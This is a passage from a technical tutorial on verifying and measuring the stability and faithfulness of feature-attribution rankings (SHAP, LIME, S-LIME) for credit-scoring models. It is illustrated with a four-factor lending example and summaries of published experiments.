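$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{M}\,(\phi_i-\phi_j)}{\sigma_{ij}}\right), \qquad \sigma_{ij}^2 = \sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{ij}$$

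where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, σ*ᵢ* is the standard deviation of feature *i*'s step, and Cov*ᵢⱼ* is the covariance between the two steps. Halving the gap between the features quadruples the samples needed for the same error. The covariance matters too, and separate intervals for the two features leave it out.

In the posterior example, how often utilisation outranks inquiries depends on the covariance between their attributions. Utilisation ranks higher in 20 per cent of the networks if the two attributions vary independently, 3 per cent if their correlation is 0.9, and 26 per cent if it is −0.9. Each feature's own percentiles are the same in all three cases.

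Kolpaczki and colleagues use this in their sampling method. In each round they draw one random set of features and measure how much the model's output changes when each feature is added to or removed from that set, so that the estimates tend to rise and fall together. They found that the best method for estimating all the Shapley values was not always the best for finding the top *k*.

Error in the value function *v* can also reverse a ranking. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) proves that if a learned approximation of *v* is off by at most ε, each Shapley value is off by at most 2ε. Two features whose values differ by less than 4ε could therefore be ranked in the wrong order, however many samples the analyst draws. This matters for conditional attributions, which need an estimated *v*.

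### Verifying a ranking after sampling

An analyst who has estimates and standard errors can test whether the observed ranking is likely to be right. A one-sided test of the leading feature against the next one can wrongly confirm the leader too often, because the analyst used the same estimates to pick the leader. If the two attributions are exactly equal, one estimate will still come out ahead, and a test at the 5 per cent level would wrongly confirm that feature as the leader 10 per cent of the time.

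Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker (2025), in *Gaussian Rank Verification*, correct for this by calculating how surprising the lead is given that the feature came out ahead. For independent, normally distributed estimates, the p-value for feature *i* against feature *j* is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1-\Phi(z_{ij})}{1-\Phi\!\left((t-m)/s\right)}, \qquad z_{ij} = \frac{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_i^2+\mathrm{SE}_j^2}}$$

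Here *m* is the best estimate of the value that the two features would share if they were equal, and *s* is the standard deviation of φ̂*ᵢ* around *m*. The threshold *t* is the larger of *m* and the highest estimate among the other features that *i* had to outrank. Usually *t* equals *m*, so the denominator is one half and the result is an ordinary two-sided p-value.

Testing only against the runner-up is not enough if the standard errors differ. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example with five variables, in which the one with the highest true mean also has a very large variance and, by chance, a low estimate. The top-ranked variable beats the runner-up with a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁹, but its p-value against the high-variance variable is 0.42. In that setting, testing only against the runner-up at the 5 per cent level gives the wrong answer at least 34 per cent of the time.

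Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, apply the test to attributions with two procedures:

1. To verify ranks, test the highest feature against all those below it. If every p-value is at most α, move to the second feature and test it against all those below it, and so on. Stop at the first failure and report only the ranks verified so far.
2. To verify a top-k set, fix *k* in advance and test each member against each feature outside the set. Accept the set only if every p-value is at most α.

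Both procedures control the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of making at least one false claim. Running many tests usually requires a stricter threshold, because each test is another chance of a false positive. The set procedure doesn't need one, because it makes a single claim and requires every test to succeed. If the set is wrong, at least one feature outside the set truly ranks as high as one inside it. The procedure can then accept the set only if the comparison between those two features gives a false positive, which has probability at most α.

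In the four-factor example, suppose the estimates equal the true values and the lender draws separate orders for each factor. After 10 orders, the estimate for utilisation has a standard error of 0.63, so inquiries lead utilisation by 0.79 standard errors and the p-value is 0.43. After 100 orders, the lead is 2.5 standard errors and the p-value is 0.012, which verifies the top two at the 5 per cent level.

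#### The experiments

Goldwasser and Hooker trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and explained 30 inputs from each. They ran random-order sampling and KernelSHAP 50 times per input and checked the verified claims against the most common ranking. No input had an error rate above α in any of the 60 combinations of dataset, estimator, procedure and error level. Runs that verified nothing counted as correct, so these error rates don't show how often the procedures produce a usable list.

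For more than a quarter of the inputs in the German credit data, the researchers could not verify even the top-ranked feature at α = 0.05. The median number of verified ranks was one, rising to two when they allowed a 20 per cent error rate. Each run used about 2,000 sampled subsets, the default in the SHAP software. The experiments ranked features by absolute value, so a top feature might have lowered the predicted risk. A lender giving reasons for a refusal would need to rank only the factors that raised the risk.

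The tests assume independent estimates, but KernelSHAP's estimates are correlated because it uses the same subsets for every feature. Its error rates still stayed within α. *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure* (Sood, 2025) provides a version that accounts for the correlations and still needs no correction for the number of features.

### Sampling until the list is verified

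Drawing more samples and testing again each time the test fails raises the error rate. When two attributions are equal, testing at the 5 per cent level after each of five equal batches falsely verifies a difference between them about 14 per cent of the time.

Goldwasser and Hooker offer two adaptive methods. SPRT-SHAP uses KernelSHAP and replaces the p-value with a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the data fit a real gap and no gap. It keeps sampling until the ratio passes a fixed threshold for every comparison. StableSHAP uses random orders and starts with 100 samples per feature. When a pair fails the test, it discards that pair's samples and draws a new set, whose size it can estimate as

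$$n' = \left(\frac{1.96}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2(\hat\sigma_i^2+\hat\sigma_j^2)$$

for α = 0.05. For utilisation and inquiries this gives 62 orders. A sample of that size succeeds only about half the time, because the new gap is as likely to come out below the planned value as above it. To have a 90 per cent chance of verifying inquiries over both utilisation and history, the lender would need about 210 orders.

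Neither method fully solves the problem of repeated testing when features are tied. SPRT-SHAP's likelihood ratio uses the observed gap as its alternative hypothesis, so with unlimited sampling of a tied pair it would eventually pass any fixed threshold. StableSHAP draws fresh samples to make each test independent of the last, but each test can still give a false positive, and three tests at the 5 per cent level have a 14 per cent chance of producing at least one. Caps on the number of samples limit both problems.

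In the experiments, observed error rates never exceeded α, though StableSHAP's reached it in several settings. The researchers counted only inputs on which a method verified the list in at least 90 per cent of its runs, which would tend to exclude near-ties. SPRT-SHAP made fewer errors but rarely verified the order of the top five within 50,000 samples. A simpler alternative is to use a pilot sample to choose the sample size and test once on fresh draws.

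Adaptive methods save computation because most features are far from the boundary. *SHAP@k* repeatedly picks the two features whose intervals overlap most across the boundary and samples only those. It stops when the overlap is smaller than a tolerance ε. It was tested on neural networks for four credit datasets, where the task was to find the four features that contributed most to each refusal. The table shows the average number of model calls for random-order sampling with ε = 0.005.

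| Dataset | Until every interval is narrower than ε | Until the top four are identified |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 397,607 | 27,982 |
| HELOC (home-equity loans) | 95,641 | 9,221 |
| UCI credit approval | 53,460 | 14,485 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10,501 | 3,184 |

The guarantee covers which features are in the set, but not their order, and it allows any feature whose value is within ε of the true *k*-th value. In the four-factor example, any two factors would qualify as the top two at a tolerance of 0.5, because even utilisation and history are within 0.5 of inquiries.

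### S-LIME

LIME needs a different test because it often selects features one at a time. At each step it adds the feature most strongly correlated with whatever the linear model has not yet explained. A small change in the perturbations can alter an early choice and every later one. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) tests each choice before moving on.

Let *ĉ*₁ and *ĉ*₂ be the two highest correlations after *n* perturbations, and let *s*² be the estimated variance of the difference between the two features' contributions from a single perturbation. S-LIME accepts the leading feature if

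$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2 > z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}}$$

where *z*_α is 1.645 for α = 0.05. The factor of 2 is there because the test predicts whether a second run would make the same choice, and both runs have sampling error. If the test fails with p-value *p*, S-LIME increases the number of perturbations to

$$n' = n\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z_p}\right)^2$$

and starts the selection again. With 1,000 perturbations and a p-value of 0.2, for example, *z*ₚ is 0.84 and the new number is about 3,800. A cap stops the method from running indefinitely when two features are equally important.

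Zhou and colleagues explained one prediction of a random forest for breast cancer 20 times. S-LIME, capped at 10,000 perturbations, selected the same first four features every time and alternated between two nearly equal ones for fifth place. Ordinary LIME, with 1,000 perturbations, varied even in its first choice. A harder test used a neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 inputs per patient. The average overlap between the top-five sets of two runs, where 1 means identical sets, rose from 0.26 with LIME to 1 with S-LIME for one patient and from 0.18 to 0.78 for another. Part of this improvement came from extra computation, since S-LIME could use up to 100,000 perturbations.

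S-LIME tests only the top two candidates at each step and does not correct for the number of steps. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore ran it with α divided by 2*k*, to account for choosing the leader and for making *k* choices. The error rate never exceeded the original α and was usually no more than 2 per cent. However, on two of the five datasets the method could not reliably verify the top five features. A successful test shows only that LIME would select the same features again with the same kernel width.

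### When no ranking can be verified

More sampling is worthwhile if the gap is small but real, though the number of orders needed rises quickly as the gap shrinks. If inquiries led utilisation by 0.05 instead of 0.5, ranking them would take about 21,000 orders instead of 210. Utilisation and history have exactly equal Shapley values, so no amount of sampling can correctly rank one above the other.

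Ties also make the top-k set ambiguous. Kolpaczki and colleagues count any set with the highest possible total as correct, so a correct top three can contain delinquency, inquiries and either utilisation or history. This rule is reasonable for scoring an algorithm, but in a lender's report it would mean that a random seed determines which reason an applicant receives. The lender could instead list two factors, or list all four and state that the last two are tied.

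*Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) provides a systematic way to report ties. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) tests pairs of features and gives feature *j* a range of possible ranks from *Lⱼ* to *Uⱼ*:

$$L_j = 1 + \#\{\text{features verified above } j\}, \qquad U_j = d - \#\{\text{features verified below } j\}$$

If the tests rank delinquency and inquiries above utilisation and history but establish no other order, the first two features each get the range 1 to 2 and the others 3 to 4. All the ranges are simultaneously correct with probability at least 1 − α if the tests control the family-wise error rate over all pairs, which requires a correction for multiple testing. Goldwasser and Hooker's rank procedure tended to verify more of the top ranks than this method on the German credit data, but the ranges are still useful when the lender wants to describe the whole list.

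If the lender has verified the set of factors but not their order, it can report the factors and say that their order has no meaning. If the set is uncertain, the lender can list every factor whose range of ranks includes a place in the top *k*, unless the rules limit the number of reasons.

Merging utilisation and history would also resolve their tie. But the merged factor would measure only their combined contribution, and an applicant may find "credit usage and length of history" less helpful than two separate reasons. Choosing the groups in advance prevents the lender from trying different groupings until one passes the test.

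### Certainty and practical importance

With enough samples, a test can confirm a difference that is too small to matter. Suppose an applicant's only adverse factor adds 0.01 to the log-odds of default. Its place at the top of the list may be certain, and a fixed top-k rule would report it, but at a 15 per cent risk of default it accounts for only about 0.13 percentage points of that risk.

The lender could exclude such a factor by setting a minimum attribution in advance, in the units of the output, and can set a minimum gap in the same way. Sood's method gives a lower confidence bound on the gap between the lowest attribution in the top-k set and the highest outside it. In the four-factor example, with 100 orders and estimates equal to the true values, this bound is about 0.1, although the actual gap is 0.5. The data would therefore support the claim that inquiries rank above utilisation,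 but not that they lead by 0.3.

The precision of the output can suggest a sensible minimum size for the attributions to report. *SkillShapley* (2026), which attributes an AI agent's success to steps in its instructions, stops sampling when further evaluations only refine values below the resolution of the benchmark's score. This saves computation, but a ranking that has stopped changing may still be wrong.

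Across draws from a posterior, one feature can have a significantly higher mean attribution than another and still rank below it in some networks. In the posterior example with independent attributions, 100 networks give a standard error of 0.06 for the average gap between inquiries and utilisation. The gap of 0.5 is more than eight standard errors, so a test would almost certainly show that inquiries have the higher mean. Utilisation would still outrank inquiries in one network out of five, and drawing more networks would not change that proportion.

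## Measuring stability

A ranking test checks whether the observed order is right, using the spread within one set of samples. An analyst can measure stability more directly by repeating the explanation with one thing changed and scoring how much the results differ. This can also reveal variation that a single run's standard errors leave out, such as the effect of retraining the model.

### What to change between runs

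A score is much easier to interpret if only one thing changes at a time.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a difference can mean |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer's seed | Model, applicant, background rows | Too few orders, subsets or perturbations |
| The background sample | Model, applicant, source population | Too few rows |
| The training seed | Training data, applicant, background rows, explainer's seed | Equally accurate models use different features |
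| The applicant's record, slightly | Model, background rows, explainer's seed | The model's output changes sharply near this applicant |
| The period the data come from | Features, explanation method | The population, the model or both have changed |

A retrained model needs a new run of the explainer, so the effects of training and explaining are easy to mix up. If the software can't fix every seed, the analyst can train several models and run the explainer several times on each. If the top-three feature lists overlap by 0.8 on average between runs on the same model and by 0.5 between runs on different models, the explainer accounts for roughly the drop from 1 to 0.8, and retraining for the further drop to 0.5.

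*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) describes three kinds of these tests, which change the input, the model or the explainer's settings. Unlike changing the seed, changing a setting such as LIME's kernel width can change the estimand. To measure sensitivity to the width, Zhao and colleagues draw pairs of widths from a plausible range and take the median ratio of the change in the attributions to the change in width.

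### Comparing two explanations

Suppose a lender runs the explainer twice on the four-factor example, as runs A and B, with 10 random orders each time. History comes before utilisation in six orders of run A and seven orders of run B. Utilisation therefore gets 2.4 in run A and 2.8 in run B, while history gets 1.6 and 1.2. Delinquency gets 3 and inquiries get 2.5 in both runs. The top two factors are delinquency and inquiries in run A, but delinquency and utilisation in run B.

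The Euclidean distance compares the sizes of the attributions:

$$D(\phi,\phi') = \sqrt{\sum_i (\phi_i-\phi'_i)^2}$$

Cosine similarity compares only their proportions, and equals 1 if one set of attributions is a positive multiple of the other. Spearman's correlation compares the ranks *rᵢ* of all *d* features:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i (r_i-r'_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

Kendall's *W* extends this to *m* runs. If *Rᵢ* is the sum of feature *i*'s ranks over the runs and *R̄* is the average of these sums, then

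$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}{m^2(d^3-d)}$$

With no ties, *W* equals (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ̄)/*m*, where ρ̄ is the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of runs.

The remaining two measures concentrate on the top of the list. The Jaccard overlap of the top-k sets *Tₖ* and *T′ₖ* is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J_k = \frac{|T_k\cap T'_k|}{|T_k\cup T'_k|}$$

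Rank-biased overlap (RBO) also takes account of order. Let *A*_ℓ be the share of the top ℓ features that two runs have in common. RBO averages these shares with weights that fall down the list:

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}p^{\ell-1}A_\ell+p^d$$

The parameter *p* sets how quickly the weights fall. Hwang and colleagues use *p* = 1 − 1/*d*, which is 0.75 for four factors.

The table gives the scores for runs A and B. For comparison, the last column shows the average score if we randomly shuffle run B's values among the factors.

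| Measure | Identical runs | Runs A and B | Run B shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0 | 0.57 | 1.72 (root mean square) |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Spearman's correlation | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Kendall's *W* | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 1 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Top-two Jaccard overlap | 1 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Shuffled attributions would still have an average cosine of 0.94, because all four values are positive and similar in size, so a cosine of 0.99 is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. Kendall's *W* can also mislead, because it averages 1/*m* for *m* unrelated rankings, which is 0.5 for two runs and 0.1 for ten. For Jaccard overlap, the chance level depends on the number of features available. Two random choices of three features have an average overlap of 0.20 if there are 10 features to choose from, and 0.04 if there are 50.

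Random shuffling is a weak baseline, since even a poor explainer should beat it. The variation from the explainer alone is often a better one. Patel's study of age bands, for example, compared the effect of the bands with the noise between reruns.

The right measure depends on how people will use the explanation. For an unordered list of four reasons, the lender should use the top-four overlap or count how often two runs give identical lists. Both should cover only factors that raised the applicant's risk. If the order matters, RBO is more useful than Spearman's correlation. With four factors, swapping two neighbours gives a Spearman correlation of 0.80 anywhere in the ranking, whereas RBO is 0.75 for a swap at the top, 0.91 in the middle and 0.95 at the bottom. An auditor who relies on the sizes of the attributions should measure how much each one changes between runs, in the units of the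 model's output.

Stability scores are hard to compare across explanations with different input units. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) ran LIME repeatedly on scanned documents and averaged Spearman's correlation over all pairs of runs. The average was 0.43 when an image-processing algorithm divided the page into patches of similar pixels, and 0.93 when the units were blocks of text. A plain grid of 16 cells scored highest, at 0.975, but hiding its top-ranked cells reduced the classifier's confidence less than hiding the top-ranked text blocks did. Similarly, a lender that merges 50 features into 10 factors may get a better stability score without improving its sampling.

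### How many runs to make

We can work out exactly how often two runs of 10 random orders agree. Each run names delinquency and inquiries with probability 0.656, delinquency and utilisation with probability 0.172, and delinquency and history with probability 0.172. Two runs therefore name the same two factors with probability

$$0.656^2+2\times0.172^2\approx0.49$$

When the lists differ, they still share delinquency, so their Jaccard overlap is 1/3. The mean overlap is 0.49 + 0.51/3 = 0.66. Agreement doesn't prove that a list is correct, because in about 12 per cent of the pairs that agree, both lists include the same wrong factor alongside delinquency.

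Five runs would usually reveal this problem, because the chance that all five give the same list is only 12 per cent. Rarer changes take more runs to find. If one run in twenty gives a different list, five runs will all give the usual list 77 per cent of the time, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one change.

Five runs per applicant can be enough to estimate average stability across thousands of applicants, but they give little information about the stability of any one applicant's explanation. Five runs form ten pairs, but the pairs share runs, so they provide less information than ten independent comparisons.

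The lender can also pool the runs by averaging them. Ten runs of 10 orders then produce the same estimate as one run of 100 orders, which gives the correct two factors 99 per cent of the time. The pooled list is much more stable than the lists from single runs, which scored 0.66.

### Two indices for LIME

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, score the selected features and their coefficients separately. If each of *m* runs selects *k* features and *Fₐ* is the set selected by run *a*, the variables stability index is

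$$\mathrm{VSI} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{a<b}\frac{|F_a\cap F_b|}{k}$$

This measure is more lenient than Jaccard overlap. For the top-two lists from runs of 10 random orders, it would average 0.74 instead of 0.66.

For the coefficients stability index (CSI), the analyst computes a 95 per cent confidence interval for each selected coefficient in each run. For feature *i*, let *nᵢ* be the number of pairs of runs that both select it, and *oᵢ* the number of those pairs whose intervals overlap. The index averages the share of overlapping pairs over the set *F* of selected features:

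$$\mathrm{CSI} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i\in F}\frac{o_i}{n_i}$$

Visani and colleagues multiply both indices by 100. They tested LIME on a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Its training data came from a pool of 56,311 loan records from Italian lenders. With ten runs and seven features per explanation, the indices were high for one combination of kernel width and regression penalty, and indicated instability for a poorly chosen combination. Computing them took about 10 seconds on a laptop.

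A high CSI is weak evidence of stability. If the intervals are accurate, two intervals for the same coefficient overlap more than 99 per cent of the time, however wide they are. LIME could therefore score as well with 50 perturbations as with 5,000. A low CSI is more informative because it suggests the intervals understate how much the coefficients vary.

### Repeated SHAP runs on four datasets

Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times for each person in four test sets, using 100 background rows per run. They explained decision trees, random forests, gradient-boosted trees and two kinds of neural network. In each comparison they changed either the training seed or the seed for the background rows.

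They compared the results with two randomised baselines. For distances, they randomly divided a total attribution of 0.4 among the features twice, with about a third of the features receiving most of it, and used the typical distance between two such divisions as the reference level. For rankings, they randomly changed a common order, using a model in which each additional pair of features out of order makes a ranking less likely by a constant factor. They varied the parameters of both baselines and used the lowest resulting level as the threshold.

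The table gives results for the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tabular data, with KernelSHAP and random background rows. The percentages are shares of all pairs of runs.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Distance above threshold | Different top three | Different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 0% | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 0% | 30% | 5.9% |
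| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 0% | 24% | not given |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 0% | 49% | 42.9% |

The contrast between the distance and top-three columns depends partly on the thresholds. Any change in the top three, even a swap between third and fourth place, exceeds the ranking threshold. The baseline formula puts the distance threshold for Give Me Some Credit at about 0.125 on the probability scale. Attributions from random rows were on average 0.006 to 0.010 away from those computed with all the training rows. The threshold was many times larger than this average error, so a distance below it doesn't show that an explanation is stable.

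Checking whether two runs rank the same feature first doesn't require a threshold. On Give Me Some Credit, two runs ranked different features first 42.9 per cent of the time, and for 67.7 per cent of the 9,000 people, the five runs did not all rank the same feature first. Using an algorithm to choose more representative background rows reduced these figures to 32.0 and 62.0 per cent. KernelSHAP could evaluate every combination of the ten features, so the differences came from the background rows. Increasing the background from 100 rows to 1,600 cut the share of pairs of runs with different top-three lists from 49 to 19 per cent.

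On German Credit, the top three features still differed in about 9 to 13 per cent of pairs of runs when every run used all 790 training rows as the background. Since the background no longer varied, the remaining differences must have come from the sampled feature subsets. KernelSHAP used at most 1,024 of the 65,536 possible subsets.

Cluster centres gave steadier but different lists for the decision tree discussed earlier, and this was typical of the models tested on Give Me Some Credit. The top three features differed from those in the full-background list in 78 to 90 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. For some of the neural networks, the two sets of results also implied different model outputs, so the change of background may not explain the whole difference.

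Even confident predictions can have unstable explanations. Hwang and colleagues compared people whose predicted probability was above 0.9 or below 0.1 with those between 0.4 and 0.6. Explanations were generally less stable for the uncertain group, but for several models on Give Me Some Credit they were as unstable or worse for the confident group. Only 6.7 per cent of people in that dataset had serious payment problems, so many of the confident predictions were probably of low risk. The attributions for such predictions can all be small and close together, in which case a slight change is enough to reorder them.

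The German applicant for whom two runs shared none of their top three features was an extreme case. No two of the applicant's five runs gave the same top-three list, and no feature appeared in four or more of the lists. For the median applicant in that dataset, three features appeared in at least four of the five lists.

These rates may not match those for refused applicants. The study explained predictions for everyone in the test data, including people a lender would approve, and ranked features by the absolute size of their attributions. It used one test split per dataset and five runs per person. It never varied the training and explainer seeds together in a full grid, so it can't show how the two effects combine.

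### Separability

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask how far down the ranking the order is reliable. They run the explainer repeatedly, estimate the distribution of each feature's attribution, and measure how little two distributions *p* and *q* overlap:

$$d(p,q) = 1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)}$$

The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap at all. An explanation is *k*-stable if *k* is the largest number of top features for which every pair reaches a chosen threshold. They use 0.9. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance Δ apart, the formula becomes

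$$d = 2-\frac{1}{\Phi(\Delta/2\sigma)}$$

A threshold of 0.9 therefore requires a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations. If the attributions vary independently, a single run would reverse the order about 3 per cent of the time.

The main experiments used 50 runs for each of 50 inputs from four datasets. Conti and colleagues found that the scores changed little with fewer runs, though on one dataset five runs made the features look more separate than they were. Their comparison averaged over 50 inputs, so five runs may be too few for one applicant. SHAP was generally more stable than LIME. With a random forest, SHAP was at least as *k*-stable as LIME for every input in two datasets and for 74 and 96 per cent of inputs in the other two.

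The measure can fail when some features' attributions vary more than others. In the four-factor example, the attribution for inquiries is exactly 2.5 in every run, while that for utilisation varies around 2. Under this formula, a single point and a spread-out distribution have almost no overlap, so their separation is close to 1. With 10 orders, however, utilisation outranks inquiries in 17 per cent of runs. Conti and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which two features have equal means but very different variances and are well separated according to the measure. Counting how often the two features swap ranks avoids this problem.

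### Retrained credit models

Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 gradient-boosted models with different seeds to predict default on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts. The models performed almost equally well, each with a 77.4 to 78.1 per cent chance of ranking a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter. For each model, Lin and Wang used SHAP's explainer for trees, averaged the absolute attributions over all accounts, and ranked the 79 features.

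Kendall's *W* was 0.98 for all features and 0.93 for the top five. The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four. For six features in the middle of the ranking, *W* was only 0.34, and one of them held 25 different ranks between 15th and 61st.

The overall figure is a poor measure of the stability of the short list a lender would report. With 79 features, randomly reordering the top five still leaves an average Spearman correlation of 0.9998. Lin and Wang's significance test rules out unrelated rankings, which nobody would expect from models trained on the same accounts. The figure of 0.34 understates stability, because Lin and Wang chose the six features whose ranks varied most. The 0.93 for the top five is the most useful of the three figures.

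Lin and Wang recommend extra stability tests before a lender uses mid-ranked features to explain a refusal. The same caution should apply to features at the bottom of the average ranking. An indicator for an eight-month payment delay consistently ranked near the bottom, probably because very few accounts had one. For a customer with such a delay, it could still be a major reason for the prediction. Testing the reasons given to individual applicants would require explaining the predictions for the same refused applicants under each retrained model.

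### Changes in the data over time

Lenders also need to know whether their explanations change as the population changes. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) sets out a way to separate this from the effect of retraining. It trains one model on the first three months of transactions and explains that model's predictions in each later month, so any change comes from the data. A parallel test adds the effect of retraining by updating the model every month. The paper also looks separately at actual fraud cases and the highest-scoring 1 per cent of transactions. A lender could similarly track refused applicants, whose explanations might change while the average across all applicants stays the same.

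*CredWise* (2026) compares average SHAP rankings for credit data from 2017 and 2018. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.996 and shared nine of their top ten features, even though the distribution of card utilisation had shifted considerably since the training period.

In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, John (2025) retrained credit models each year on data labelled 2015 to 2024. Cosine similarity between the average attributions in successive years was at least 0.991. Kendall's tau (the share of feature pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. At 0.76, about 12 per cent of pairs changed order. The lowest Jaccard overlap between top-ten lists was 0.82, meaning they shared nine features, as in *CredWise*. John refers to simulated recession conditions, so the results are weak evidence about real borrowers.

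Both sets of results concern averages over many people. One applicant's explanation can change when the background population does, even if the model and the applicant stay the same. In the earlier population, where 20 per cent of people have a short history, utilisation gets 2.4 and inquiries get 2.5. If that share rises to 30 per cent, utilisation gets 2.6 and overtakes inquiries. Keeping the old background would preserve the original order but compare the applicant with an outdated population. A lender that updates the background should record the date and compare the old and new lists, so that it doesn't mistake the change for sampling error.

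### Small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure how fast an explanation changes near an input *x*. Their local Lipschitz estimate is the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

where *B*_ε(*x*) is the set of inputs within a distance ε of *x*. The result depends on the units of the features and the size of the neighbourhood. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore use it to compare methods and set no universal limit for an acceptable score. In their two-dimensional example, LIME and SHAP were stable for a linear model but varied considerably over small distances for a neural network.

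Sampling error can inflate this estimate, because dividing even a small random difference by a tiny distance gives a large ratio. Using the same background rows and random orders for both inputs reduces the problem. The analyst should also rerun the explainer on the original input to see how much the attributions vary when the input doesn't change.

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, avoid sampling error by using exact Shapley values for tree models. They add random noise of about 3 per cent to each numerical feature, explain 20 altered copies, and compute

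$$\mathrm{CIES}(x) = \max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\overline{|\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(x')|}}{\sum_i w_i\,|\phi_i(x)|}\right)$$

The bar denotes an average over the copies, and the weight *wᵢ* is inversely proportional to the feature's original rank. A score of 1 means nothing changed. On German Credit, the random forest averaged 0.97 and one type of gradient-boosted model averaged 0.89. These scores may overstate stability, because 13 of the 20 features were categorical and the noise left them unchanged. The published algorithm also adds the noise after standardising the features, so values close to the average hardly move.

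Averages can hide very unstable cases. On a dataset about employees leaving their jobs, one model averaged 0.70, but the scores for individual employees ranged from 0 to 0.89.

### When the model itself is unstable

Because the Shapley values in that experiment were exact, the differences came from the models. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves that if a model's output changes by at most *L* times the distance between any two nearby inputs, exact SHAP attributions change by at most 2√*d* *L* times that distance. Explanations of a smooth model therefore have a guaranteed level of stability. The bound is only an upper limit, so explanations of a less smooth model may still be stable.

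Explanations can be exactly right and still get a very poor stability score. For example, the earlier model counts utilisation as high from 80 per cent, so it treats two applicants with short histories differently if their utilisation is 79.9 and 80.1 per cent. Their correct attributions for utilisation and history differ by 2 each, so the Lipschitz estimate is at least 14 per percentage point, and it doubles each time we halve the distance between them.

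If sampling more orders and background rows doesn't remove a difference between the explanations for two inputs, or for two trained models, the difference reflects how the models behave. Averaging the explanations would hide the cutoff from the applicant at 80.1 per cent, who could remove the joint penalty by paying off a small part of the balance. If the lender thinks the jump is unreasonable, it should change the model and then explain the new one.

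## Measuring faithfulness

An explainer can return the same list of features on every run and still misdescribe the model. To check a list against the model, an analyst changes the features it names, or the features it leaves out, and records how the output responds. Published tests differ in which features they change together, what they put in their place, and which responses they count as evidence that the explanation is faithful.

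Let *s(x)* be the model's score for applicant *x*, with higher values favouring refusal. In the four-factor example, *s* is the log-odds of default relative to the reference applicant's, so the refused applicant scores 9.5. Resetting a factor means giving it the reference applicant's value.

### Testing the amounts

An attribution of 3 for delinquency can be read as a prediction that resetting delinquency would lower the score by 3. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, measures the error of such predictions:

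$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\right]$$

*I* is a random change to the input, φᵀ*I* is the fall in the score predicted from the attributions, and the term in square brackets is the actual fall. Lower values are better.

Suppose *I* resets one of the four factors, chosen at random. The model's output falls by 4 for utilisation, 4 for history, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. The corresponding Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5. They are too low by 2 for both utilisation and history, which gives an infidelity of 2. Attributions equal to the four falls would have an infidelity of 0, the best possible value.

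If *I* instead resets a random subset, with all 16 subsets equally likely, the result reverses. The Shapley values miss by 2 on the half of subsets that contain exactly one of utilisation and history, so their infidelity is still 2. The attributions 4, 4, 3 and 2.5 miss by 4 on the quarter of subsets that contain both, so their infidelity rises to 4.

Faithfulness correlation drops the requirement that the amounts match and checks only whether they rise and fall together. The analyst fixes a subset size *n*, resets many random subsets *S* of that size, and computes

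$$\mathrm{Corr}_{|S|=n}\Bigl(s(x)-s(x^{\setminus S}),\ \sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Bigr)$$

where *x*^∖*S* is the applicant with the factors in *S* reset. For the exact Shapley values in the four-factor example, the correlation is −0.75 with subsets of one factor, 0.45 with two and 0.95 with three. The first figure is negative because utilisation and history have the smallest Shapley values but the largest individual effects. An analyst who tried only one subset size could judge the same attributions excellent or worse than useless.

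*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a check that takes less computation, the share of inputs on which changing the top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one. The exact Shapley values fail this check too, because resetting delinquency, the top-ranked feature, lowers the score by 3, while resetting utilisation, the bottom-ranked one, lowers it by 4.

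### Testing a short list

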